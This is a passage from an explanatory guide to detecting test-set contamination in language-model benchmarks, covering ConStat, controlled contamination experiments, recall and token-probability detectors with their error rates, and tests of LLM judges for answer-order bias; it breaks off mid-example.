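Here *s* is the target model's score on each benchmark, and *F* gives the proportion of reference models at or below a given score. ConStat fits a smooth curve to this relationship, then repeatedly resamples the models and the items to measure how much the estimate varies.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark. Reference models of that rank score about 37% on the original benchmark, but this model scores 72%, so the estimated effect is 35 points. Subtracting the model's comparison score from its original score would understate the effect at 12 points, because the original benchmark is much harder.

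ConStat was tested on 61 usable versions of two small models, which had been deliberately contaminated in many different ways. With rephrased items, it detected contamination in 89.1% of the 46 versions trained on the original wording. With new items written by GPT-4 Turbo, it detected contamination in 98.4% of all 61. Because every version was contaminated, the experiment could not measure false positives, although the significance threshold is meant to limit them to 5%.

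On GSM8K, the model versions that the test with rephrased items missed had been trained on paraphrases of the items or for only one pass through them. Both are more typical of accidental contamination than repeated training on exact copies is. Among the versions the test detected, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with rephrased ones. An evaluator who can choose between the two should use new items.

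The estimates are relative to the reference models, so if those are contaminated too, ConStat will understate the effect. The comparison benchmark must also have the same format as the original. When the team compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, the estimated effect for Microsoft's small Phi-2 model was 36 points. They suspected that much of this came from the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately.

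### Training small models on the MATH test set

An experiment can measure the exposure effect directly by training otherwise identical models with and without the test items. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with MATH, the benchmark of competition problems on which they found the harness bug. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The training data was filtered web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training data for each model size stayed the same.

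With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to zero, as the clean ones did. At around 100 copies, the scores rose sharply towards the maximum. That is a very large amount of contamination, because the test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's.

The gains disappeared when the team altered the problems. No model in the reported results scored above 0.04% on rephrased problems with the same numbers or on problems with the same wording but new numbers, even after training on 316 copies. The clean models scored about the same. These models had no underlying mathematical ability, so they could solve almost nothing without the memorised text. A larger model that can solve some of the problems without memorisation would lose only part of its score on the altered versions.

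The effect on loss appeared at much lower doses than the effect on accuracy. The team fitted a curve to the loss on the MATH test solutions as training compute *C* increased, separately for each number of copies *R*:

$$\text{loss}(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\, C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

The floor, *E*, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Its estimated value for clean training was 3.594. Almost every model trained with just one copy of the test set in its data had a loss below that. With 316 copies, the floor fell to 0.0347, which corresponds to a probability of about 97% for each correct token, compared with less than 3% at the clean floor. The clean floor is extrapolated from five small models, so its exact value is uncertain. But the result shows that a single exposure to the test set can clearly raise the probabilities a model gives to its tokens without helping the model answer more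 questions.

Memorised solutions were also fragile, because a model reciting one has to get every token right. If it had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Raising the temperature makes a wrong token more likely. Scores stayed fairly steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores for models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut them by a factor of up to 40 for the most contaminated models. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same increase cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400.

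The team explained this by measuring the loss at each position *t* in a solution, which in most cases followed another curve:

$$\text{loss}_t \approx E + A\, t^{-\alpha}$$

If the floor *E* is clearly above zero, every extra token carries a minimum risk of error, and the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero, the effect of length depends on α, which measures how quickly the model becomes more certain as it recites. When α is 1 or less, the chance still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. When α is above 1, the risk of error falls so quickly that the chance levels off, and the model can recite very long solutions. Raising the temperature acts like lowering α, which can move a model from reliable recitation to failure.

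Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use this as a test by raising the temperature and looking for an unusually steep drop in performance, especially on long solutions. Nobody has yet established how well this works on large models, which can often reach the right answer by a different path after straying from a memorised one. Evaluators would also need reference models for comparison, because uncontaminated models also do worse at high temperatures.

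Later training can weaken the effect of contamination. Extra web text diluted the test items and raised heavily contaminated models' loss on the MATH solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test items. It raised test loss for models that had seen more, apparently because those models forgot some memorised solutions. A developer who sees a benchmark score fall after fine-tuning on similar problems should consider whether contamination had inflated the earlier score.

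### Measuring exposure with answers nobody could work out

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built tasks that no model could solve without having seen the answer. Each task describes a small program with a value missing, gives an arbitrary key, and lists four possible values. A private registry links the key to the correct value. Any of the four would produce a working program, but only the registered one passes every hidden test. A model that has not seen the registry can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

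Singh generated 2,048 task families, half in the database language SQL and half in Python, each with three versions of the same task. For each language, he divided the families into two equal groups and trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model), one on each group's answers. So for every family, one adapter had been trained on the answer and the other had not. The exposure effect is the average difference in accuracy between them. Because both adapters are tested on the same tasks and had equivalent general training, neither task difficulty nor the general effect of fine-tuning can explain the difference.

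He ran the experiment on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The last three columns give the exposure effect in percentage points.

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Original task | Paraphrased task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
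| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

The 95% interval excludes zero for all twelve effects. Paraphrasing the task hardly changed the effects. Renaming the tables, columns or data fields without changing the program's logic, which Singh calls an isomorphic transformation, reduced the effect by about half in two of the four cases and made little difference in the other two.

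The experiment shows that exposure caused the gains, but their size depends heavily on the setup. Singh applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength and used a much higher temperature for Gemma on SQL than elsewhere. He trained only one adapter per group in each case, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs. The figures are therefore unsuitable for correcting scores on other benchmarks.

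### Why rephrasing removed one effect and not the other

Rephrasing removed the gains on MATH but barely reduced those in LeakScale, most likely because the models had memorised different things. In the MATH experiment, they learned long solutions that followed a particular wording, so new wording removed the cue. In LeakScale, they learned a short link between a key and a value. Every version of a task keeps the same key, four options and answer, so paraphrasing the surrounding text leaves the cue in place. Changing the numbers in a MATH problem also makes the memorised answer wrong, and LeakScale has no equivalent change.

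The training differed too. The MATH models saw each problem in one fixed format, as a small part of learning to predict all the text in their data. Singh's adapters saw each answer 32 times in each of two formats, one of them a bare lookup of the key, and were trained to predict only the answer. This encourages a model to link the answer to the key regardless of the surrounding text.

Size probably matters as well. Mistral 7B has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest MATH model, and Gemma about 90 times as many. Mistral and Gemma had also already learned to understand ordinary instructions, so they were better able to recognise a familiar task in new words. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so we don't know how much each contributes. The ConStat results fall in between, with models of roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters keeping part of their gains on rephrased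 GSM8K problems.

For large models on real benchmarks, the LeakScale result is probably the better guide when the answer is short, such as a multiple-choice option or a fact. The MATH result is more relevant when a model has to reproduce a long solution exactly.

### Interpreting a drop, or the lack of one

A drop on altered items shows that the model's success depended partly on something specific to the originals. An exposure effect is the best explanation if reference models of similar ability drop less and people have confirmed that the altered items are sound. The model need not have seen exact copies, and the drop does not show which training stage was responsible. Developers can also produce a similar pattern without training on the items, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best on the benchmark.

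If the score does not drop, the model may never have seen the items, may have seen them without benefiting, or may have gained an advantage that carries over to the altered items. LeakScale shows that this last possibility is a serious one for rephrased items. Changing the numbers is a stricter test than rephrasing, and using new items is stricter still, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that even a test with new items can miss an effect.

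Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy on the trained half rose from 66% to 86–88%, and accuracy on the other half rose by just as much. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there. On MBPP, a coding benchmark, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the trained half and only 2.4 points on the other half.

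In a more realistic version, the team trained three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of MuSR items. Each affected item had four duplicates, a rate the team estimated from the Olmo 3 data. Accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.

A model that improves on unseen MuSR items has learned something real, but if the gain is confined to items in the style of MuSR, a high score is poor evidence of general reasoning ability. An evaluator who compares old and new MuSR items would see no drop and might wrongly conclude that training on the benchmark had not affected the score. The validation of ConStat has the same problem, because it treated the gap between the trained and untrained halves of a benchmark as the true effect. To look for gains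 that extend to new items in the same style, evaluators need a different benchmark that tests the same ability in a similar format and is easy enough that the model scores well above chance.

### Correcting a score with planted test items

A developer who expects some contamination can prepare for it before training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately plant some test items in the training data, with a known number of copies of each, and keep others out. After training, they can compare the probabilities the model gives to planted items and to clean ones. This tells them how to convert those probabilities into an estimate, *m*, of the chance that any other item was contaminated. They also use a different language model to estimate *q*, the chance that the model would have answered the item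 correctly without exposure. With *y* as the actual grade, 1 or 0, the corrected score is:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i q_i + (1 - m_i)\, y_i\big]$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model answers an item correctly, the chance of contamination is 90%, and the chance of a correct answer without exposure (*q*) is 40%. The item then counts for 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1. A simpler method gives less weight to items that were probably contaminated, without estimating *q*.

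Wei and colleagues tested both methods on two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included test items. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU items, 30% of them contaminated, and treated the clean model's score as the true score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight on suspect items | Full correction |
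|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium items, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. It does little when contamination is light, but light contamination barely inflates the score. When the contaminated items are mostly easy, the correction takes away substantial credit the model deserved, because it would have got those items right anyway. When they are mostly hard, the error is still 15 points after correction. A developer therefore needs some idea of which items leaked before trusting the corrected score.

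Only about ten planted items were needed to calibrate the estimate of contamination, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well as benchmark items. Estimating *q* took several hundred clean items. The simulation covered only exact copies, so it does not show whether the method works for paraphrases or translations. Any improvement on unseen items also counted as genuine ability, so the method would not correct the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR.

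An outside evaluator cannot plant items in a model that already exists. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Zhe and Sakuma, 2026) offers an alternative for evaluators with access to the model's internals. It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each question, guided by a less contaminated reference model, to steer it away from memorised answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers who plant items should release them so that auditors can run their own analyses.

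## Testing for contamination through recall and token probabilities

Altered and new items show how far a score depends on the original questions, but they can't show directly that the model saw those questions in training. Other tests look for traces of the text itself. If the training data is public, an evaluator can search it. Otherwise the evidence has to come from the model, which may complete an item from memory or give its words unusually high probabilities. The tests need different kinds of access:

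| Test | What the evaluator needs | What the test can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The training text, or a similar public collection | Single items |
| Partial-prompt completion | A model that will continue plain text | Single items, if enough of the text is missing |
| Token-probability tests | The model's probability for each token of a text the evaluator supplies | Whole benchmarks; single items only weakly |
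| CoDeC | The same probabilities, and about 100 items or more | Whole datasets |
| Truncated reasoning | Answers, and versions of the items with new numbers | Whole benchmarks |

### Searching the training data

A corpus search checks whether a run of words from each benchmark item appears verbatim in the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that makes these searches practical on internet-scale collections. The project's website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists the share of each benchmark's items found in eight public collections. The figure for GSM8K was 74.2% in one 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.7% in the release listed before it. An evaluator therefore needs to know exactly which data a developer used.

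A match shows that the text was available, but the developer may have filtered it out before training. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence against contamination, because exact matching misses the paraphrases and translations described in the previous section. Most developers of large models don't publish their training data.

### Completing an item from its first part

Partial-prompt completion tests whether a model can recite an item:

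1. Cut each item after a fixed share of its words, such as 60%.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, without instructions or chat formatting, and have it continue with the most probable token at each step.
3. Compare the continuation with the missing part. An exact match requires the same words. A looser measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and evaluators often flag an item when it reaches 0.75 out of 1.
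4. Repeat the test on items the model cannot have seen, to measure false positives.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. One problem asks how many integers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

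When shown 60% of each problem, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly.

The finding mattered for research on training methods because other teams had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result but found no reliable improvement from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems.

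A model can also produce an exact match by guessing well. The invented baker item from the first section has 20 words. If the prompt includes the first 80% of them, the missing text is "many rolls are left?", which any competent model could supply. If it includes only the first 60%, the missing text also contains the number of rolls sold, which a model would have to remember or guess by luck.

### How often the completion test is wrong

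*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often exact match wrongly flags clean problems. It tested seven open models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, for a total of 420 model-problem pairs. With 40% or 60% of the problem shown, exact match produced no false positives. At 80%, it flagged 8.6% of the pairs, largely because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n". Three of the models might have been trained on the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models.

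ROUGE-L was less reliable. At a 60% prefix, it flagged 2.1% of the clean pairs overall and 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH-500, its flag rate depended heavily on how much text remained after the prefix. For the same model and prefix, it flagged 31.5% of problems with at most 8 words left and 5.5% of those with at least 25. The test may have missed some real recall in the longer passages, which are harder to recite. But the pattern held for all seven models, and more than a third of MATH-500 problems have 8 words or fewer left after a 60% prefix.

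Stock phrases explained only about a fifth of the flags. More often, the start of a particular problem made its ending predictable. If several unrelated models can complete a problem, its ending is probably easy to guess, so Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same problem. A flag counted as specific to the model only if the model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 and the median for the other families was below 0.5.

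The table gives the results on MATH-500 with 60% of each problem shown, as percentages of the 500 problems.

| Model | ROUGE-L flags | Flags left after comparison | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
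| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The comparison removed at least 80% of the flags for the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it left about half, and that remainder hardly changed with the length of the prefix (9.8% to 12.0%), as expected of real recall. The comparison also discards correct flags when the other families memorised the same problem.

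These results support the main finding of Wu and colleagues, who used exact match at a 60% prefix, the setting in which Anand found no false positives. AIME problems differ in style from MATH-500 problems, so the false-positive rate on MATH-500 may be above zero. But even if all of Llama's matches were lucky guesses, guessing would account for only about 4 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 55 points.

The test also misses problems that a model saw in training. Anand took a 15-word passage from each of the 346 MATH-500 problems that were long enough and found 183 of the passages in the training data of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The problems that the test flagged for Olmo 3 did not correspond to these matches. Olmo 3 completed 1 of the 28 problems whose passage appeared in a large public web collection, and 16 of the 163 whose passage appeared in neither that collection nor OLMo 2's training data. This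 evidence is indirect because Olmo 3's own training data has no search index and its developers removed MATH problems from the later training stages.

### Statistics on token probabilities

Training on a text usually raises the probability a model gives to it, even if the model can't recite it. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, mostly relies on this. The simplest test computes the cross-entropy loss on the item's text and treats a low value as a sign of exposure, but text that is easy to predict also has a low loss.

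Min-K% Prob looks only at the least probable tokens, such as an unusual name or number. As *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) explains, difficult tokens should reveal more about exposure than boilerplate that any model predicts well. If *S* is the set of the *k*% least probable tokens in a text *x*, the score is:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

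In an invented example with two ten-token texts, the model gives eight tokens in the first text a probability of 0.9 and the other two a probability of 0.02. It gives every token in the second text a probability of 0.42. Both texts have a loss of 0.87, but with *k* = 20 the first has a Min-K% score of 3.91 and the second 0.87. Min-K% rates the second text as more likely to have been in the training data because its least likely tokens have higher probabilities.

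A variant, Min-K%++, first adjusts for how predictable each position is. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) gives the adjustment:

$$s_i = \frac{\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities across the model's vocabulary at that position. Other tests make small changes to the text and check whether the original is unusually probable compared with the altered versions.

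These methods perform poorly on single texts from pretraining data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings they barely beat random guessing. The models had trained on an enormous amount of data for only a few passes, so each text had little effect on the model. Unseen texts also often resembled seen ones.

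Some earlier tests succeeded because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods, so the tests could separate them by topic or style. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point to "blind" methods that beat published tests on the same data without using the model at all. A fairer trial uses a model with public training data and saved checkpoints, and compares text the model processed just before a checkpoint with similar text it had not yet reached.

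### CoDeC: adding examples from the same dataset

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, uses token probabilities differently. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that a few examples usually help a model predict more text of the same kind. If the model trained on the dataset, it already knows the style and format, and another memorised example may interfere with its recall. The test has four steps:

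1. Compute the average log-probability of an item's tokens when the item stands alone.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it, and compute the average again for the original item's tokens.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. The difference, Δ, is negative if the added example lowered the model's confidence.
4. Repeat for every item and report the proportion with a negative difference.

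$$\text{CoDeC score} = \frac{\text{number of items with } \Delta < 0}{\text{number of items}}$$

If confidence fell on 430 of 500 items, for instance, the score would be 86%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Adding labels such as "Question:" to the prompt can lower the score even for data the model trained on.

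In its main trial, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for loss and 0.785 for Min-K%. But the seen datasets were parts of large training collections, while the unseen ones were mostly newer benchmarks, news and websites. The trial did not test whether CoDeC could tell a benchmark's training questions from its test questions. It may not be able to, because fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen.

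### An audit of three detectors

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on models whose training data they knew. The other two methods combine evidence from many texts to try to offset the weakness of single-text tests.

LLM Dataset Inference needs a suspect set and a reference set of similar texts that the model has not seen. It computes several token-probability scores for every text and uses part of the data to learn how to combine them. It then tests on the remaining data whether the suspect texts score as more familiar than the reference texts. When there is no reference set, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model on part of the suspect data to write imitation texts. It then checks whether the audited model's token probabilities help separate real texts from imitations, beyond what the wording alone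 reveals.

Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct, or 60%. An inconclusive CoDeC score, between 60% and 80%, did not count as correct. Adding up the results for each method gives:

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, samples of pretraining data | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
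| Medical models | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish-language models | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pythia models, where the reference texts came from the same source as the suspect texts. On OLMo 2, it falsely detected training on MMLU and DROP for all three model sizes. The team had compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions, which probably differ in difficulty or style. The method also failed to detect training on MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in every medical model.

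Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on the Pythia models because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good imitator. A classifier given only the wording could separate real from imitation texts with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, which left little for the token probabilities to add. With an imitator trained on nearly all the data, correct outcomes rose from 12 to 23 of 32. On OLMo 2, the method detected only one of the three contaminated cases. It still got 13 of 15 cases right because the other 12 were clean and it rarely reported contamination.

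CoDeC reported contamination for all 32 Pythia samples, although the models had never seen half of them. It detected the kind of text the models had trained on but did not distinguish the parts used in training from the rest. This makes it unsuitable for checking whether a developer trained on a benchmark's test questions or only on its official training questions, which is usually legitimate.

### Invalid comparisons and samples that are too small

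A detector can fail because its two sets of text were not comparable or because the sample was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) offer a way to distinguish these two causes in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*

They check the comparison by training a classifier to separate the suspect and reference sets from the text alone, without using the model under test. If it succeeds, the detector may be responding to the same differences in the text. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 in six trials where the two sets came from different sources, but only 0.48 to 0.54 when they split a single source at random. If the comparison is invalid, a larger sample only makes the false positive look more certain. Differences between the sets probably also explain the audit's false positives on MMLU and DROP.

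If the comparison is valid, the next step is to work out how much contamination the test could have found. This depends on the number of items, *m*, and on how well the score separates seen from clean items:

$$e = \frac{|\text{mean score of seen items} - \text{mean score of clean items}|}{\text{standard deviation of clean items}}$$

If a fraction α of the benchmark is contaminated, the average score shifts by α*e* standard deviations, while chance moves it by about 1/√*m*. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable fraction is roughly:

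$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

If *e* were 0.5 (an invented value), a test with 500 items would reliably detect contamination only if it affected at least 22% of the benchmark. Detecting contamination that affected 5% would take about 9,900 items, more than most benchmarks have.

Even this is optimistic, because in nine valid trials the sample sizes that the formula recommended gave a 1% to 74% chance of detection instead of the intended 80%. Simulating the test on known seen and clean items gave safer sample sizes. Outside evaluators of a closed model usually have no such items, so they can't calculate *e* or say what the test would have missed.

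The strength of the signal also depends on what the model saw in training. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 items. The standardised effect on loss was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for text with the words shuffled, and indistinguishable from zero for answers without the questions. A loss-based test will miss a leak that doesn't change the loss, however large the sample.

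### When later training hides the evidence

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, and later training can change what contamination tests find. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. Accuracy on those items jumped, then fell back almost to the level of a clean model. They then trained both models on clean data, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. After this training, the contaminated versions led by more than 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons, a gap that an audit of the base model's scores would have missed.

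Reinforcement learning can also weaken the traces of contamination that detectors rely on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this training lowered detectors' AUROC towards chance, while about 7 points of score inflation remained.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can hide recall in two ways. In the first, the contaminated model is the one being trained. The R1-Distill models in Anand's study started from Qwen2.5-Math models, and the larger one started from the model that recited over half of MATH-500. After distillation, no more than 3.4% of problems produced a flag specific to either model. The distilled models may still have benefited from the contamination, but Anand did not test this.

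In the second, the contaminated model is the teacher. The student never sees the benchmark, so a recall test would probably find nothing. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on benchmark questions and had them generate unrelated material for students, including sequences of numbers. A small student trained on such sequences scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, compared with 47.4% when the teacher had not trained on the benchmark.

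That gap is large, but the ARC teacher had trained only on the official training questions, so the student benefited from the teacher's practice, not from leaked test answers. The GPQA teacher had trained on questions that included the test items, and the gap was only 1.5 points with number sequences and 5.1 points with ordinary text. On a 198-question test, those gaps are 3 and 10 questions, and either could be chance. The study shows that a teacher's benchmark training can benefit a student through unrelated data, but it is weaker evidence that leaked test answers can benefit a student in the same way.

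### Cutting off the reasoning

A model that has memorised an answer may still write out a plausible solution, which makes recall look like reasoning. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by making the model answer immediately, without writing out a solution, on both the original questions and reworded versions with new numbers. A model that can calculate the answers this way should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised them should do better on the originals.

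Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained on MATH's official training questions. Without reasoning, it correctly answered 49.3% of a sample of those questions, but only 31.3% when the numbers in them were changed. On GSM1K, a benchmark published after the model was trained, it scored 23.3% on the original questions and 22.2% on the renumbered ones. When the model could reason normally, the original and renumbered questions were about equally hard.

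This test can find exposure that recall tests miss. When Lan and colleagues paraphrased the MATH questions but kept the numbers, the model still got 43.1% right without reasoning, while the overlap in a completion test fell from 0.62 to 0.27. The no-reasoning test also flagged models that the team had fine-tuned only on paraphrased questions, and it did not flag the questions they had held back.

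The evidence on false positives comes from only a few clean datasets. The test requires questions whose numbers the evaluator can change, and a model that follows an instruction not to reason. With open models, the evaluator can prevent reasoning by writing the start of the final answer, but many hosted models don't allow this.

### Reading a positive result

1. For a completion test, count exact matches with at most 60% of the item shown and at least 15 words missing. Subtract what clean items and other model families produce. At an 80% prefix, Anand's error rate would mean about 43 false flags on a clean 500-item benchmark.
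2. For a probability test, try to separate the two sets from the text alone. If that works, discard the result, however small the p-value.
3. Read a high CoDeC score as a sign that the model knows this kind of data. Look for other evidence before concluding that it saw the test items.
4. Report a result that passes these checks as evidence of exposure. To estimate how much the score rose, compare the original items with altered and new ones.

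### Reading a negative result

1. Report the smallest contaminated fraction that the test could have detected. If nobody can calculate it, call the result inconclusive.
2. Find out how the developer made the model. If it started from another model or learned from one, test that model too.
3. Add a test that relies on a different trace. A model that can't complete the questions may still know the answers, which truncated reasoning can reveal.
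4. Don't certify a benchmark as clean on the basis of these tests. That requires records of the training data, including the data behind any teacher model.

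## Testing whether a judge responds to answer order or length

Unlike contamination, judge bias affects the grades rather than the model's answers, so the tests below use saved outputs. Each test changes something that should not affect the grade, such as the order of two answers, and checks whether the grade stays the same. Evaluators also need some human grades, because a judge can pass these tests and still be wrong about quality.

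### Pairwise and single-answer grading

A judge can compare two answers, with or without the option of a tie (pairwise grading), or score one answer at a time (single-answer grading). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tradeoff. Pairwise grading requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, from 45 pairings per question for 10 models to 190 for 20. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences between answers.

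*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows how many differences in quality can be missed when a judge scores answers separately. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer was known to be better. It made a choice in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time.

But irrelevant features change pairwise judgments more easily. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges tend to reward but that don't improve an answer. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of single-answer scores. Single-answer grading has order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the grading criteria, so evaluators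 should shuffle those lists as well.

### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

Running the judge several times on the same material, with the answers in the same order, is a common way to check whether its verdicts are consistent. This check can't detect order bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 judges gave consistent verdicts when a comparison was repeated and when the two answers were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku judged each comparison three times on DevBench, a software development benchmark, and on average 90% of its verdicts matched its most common verdict for that comparison. When the answers were swapped, it gave a consistent verdict on only 23% of pairs, mostly because it preferred whichever answer came second.

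*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of this kind so far, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. It measured repeatability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. Two judges had repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

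Evaluators need to measure the judge's repeatability as a control for the swap test. They should turn off response caching first, or the software may return a stored verdict.

### The swap test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of real answers from the models under comparison, including some of similar quality.
2. Have the judge compare each pair with model X's answer first, then with model Y's answer first, using the same prompt and settings.
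3. Convert each verdict from a position to a model, and sort the pairs by what happened in the two orders.
4. Repeat some comparisons in the same order, to see how many verdicts change anyway.

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs and no ties:

| Result across the two orders | Pairs | X's wins when shown first | X's wins when shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins both times | 55 | 55 | 55 |
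| Y wins both times | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| The first answer wins both times | 18 | 18 | 0 |
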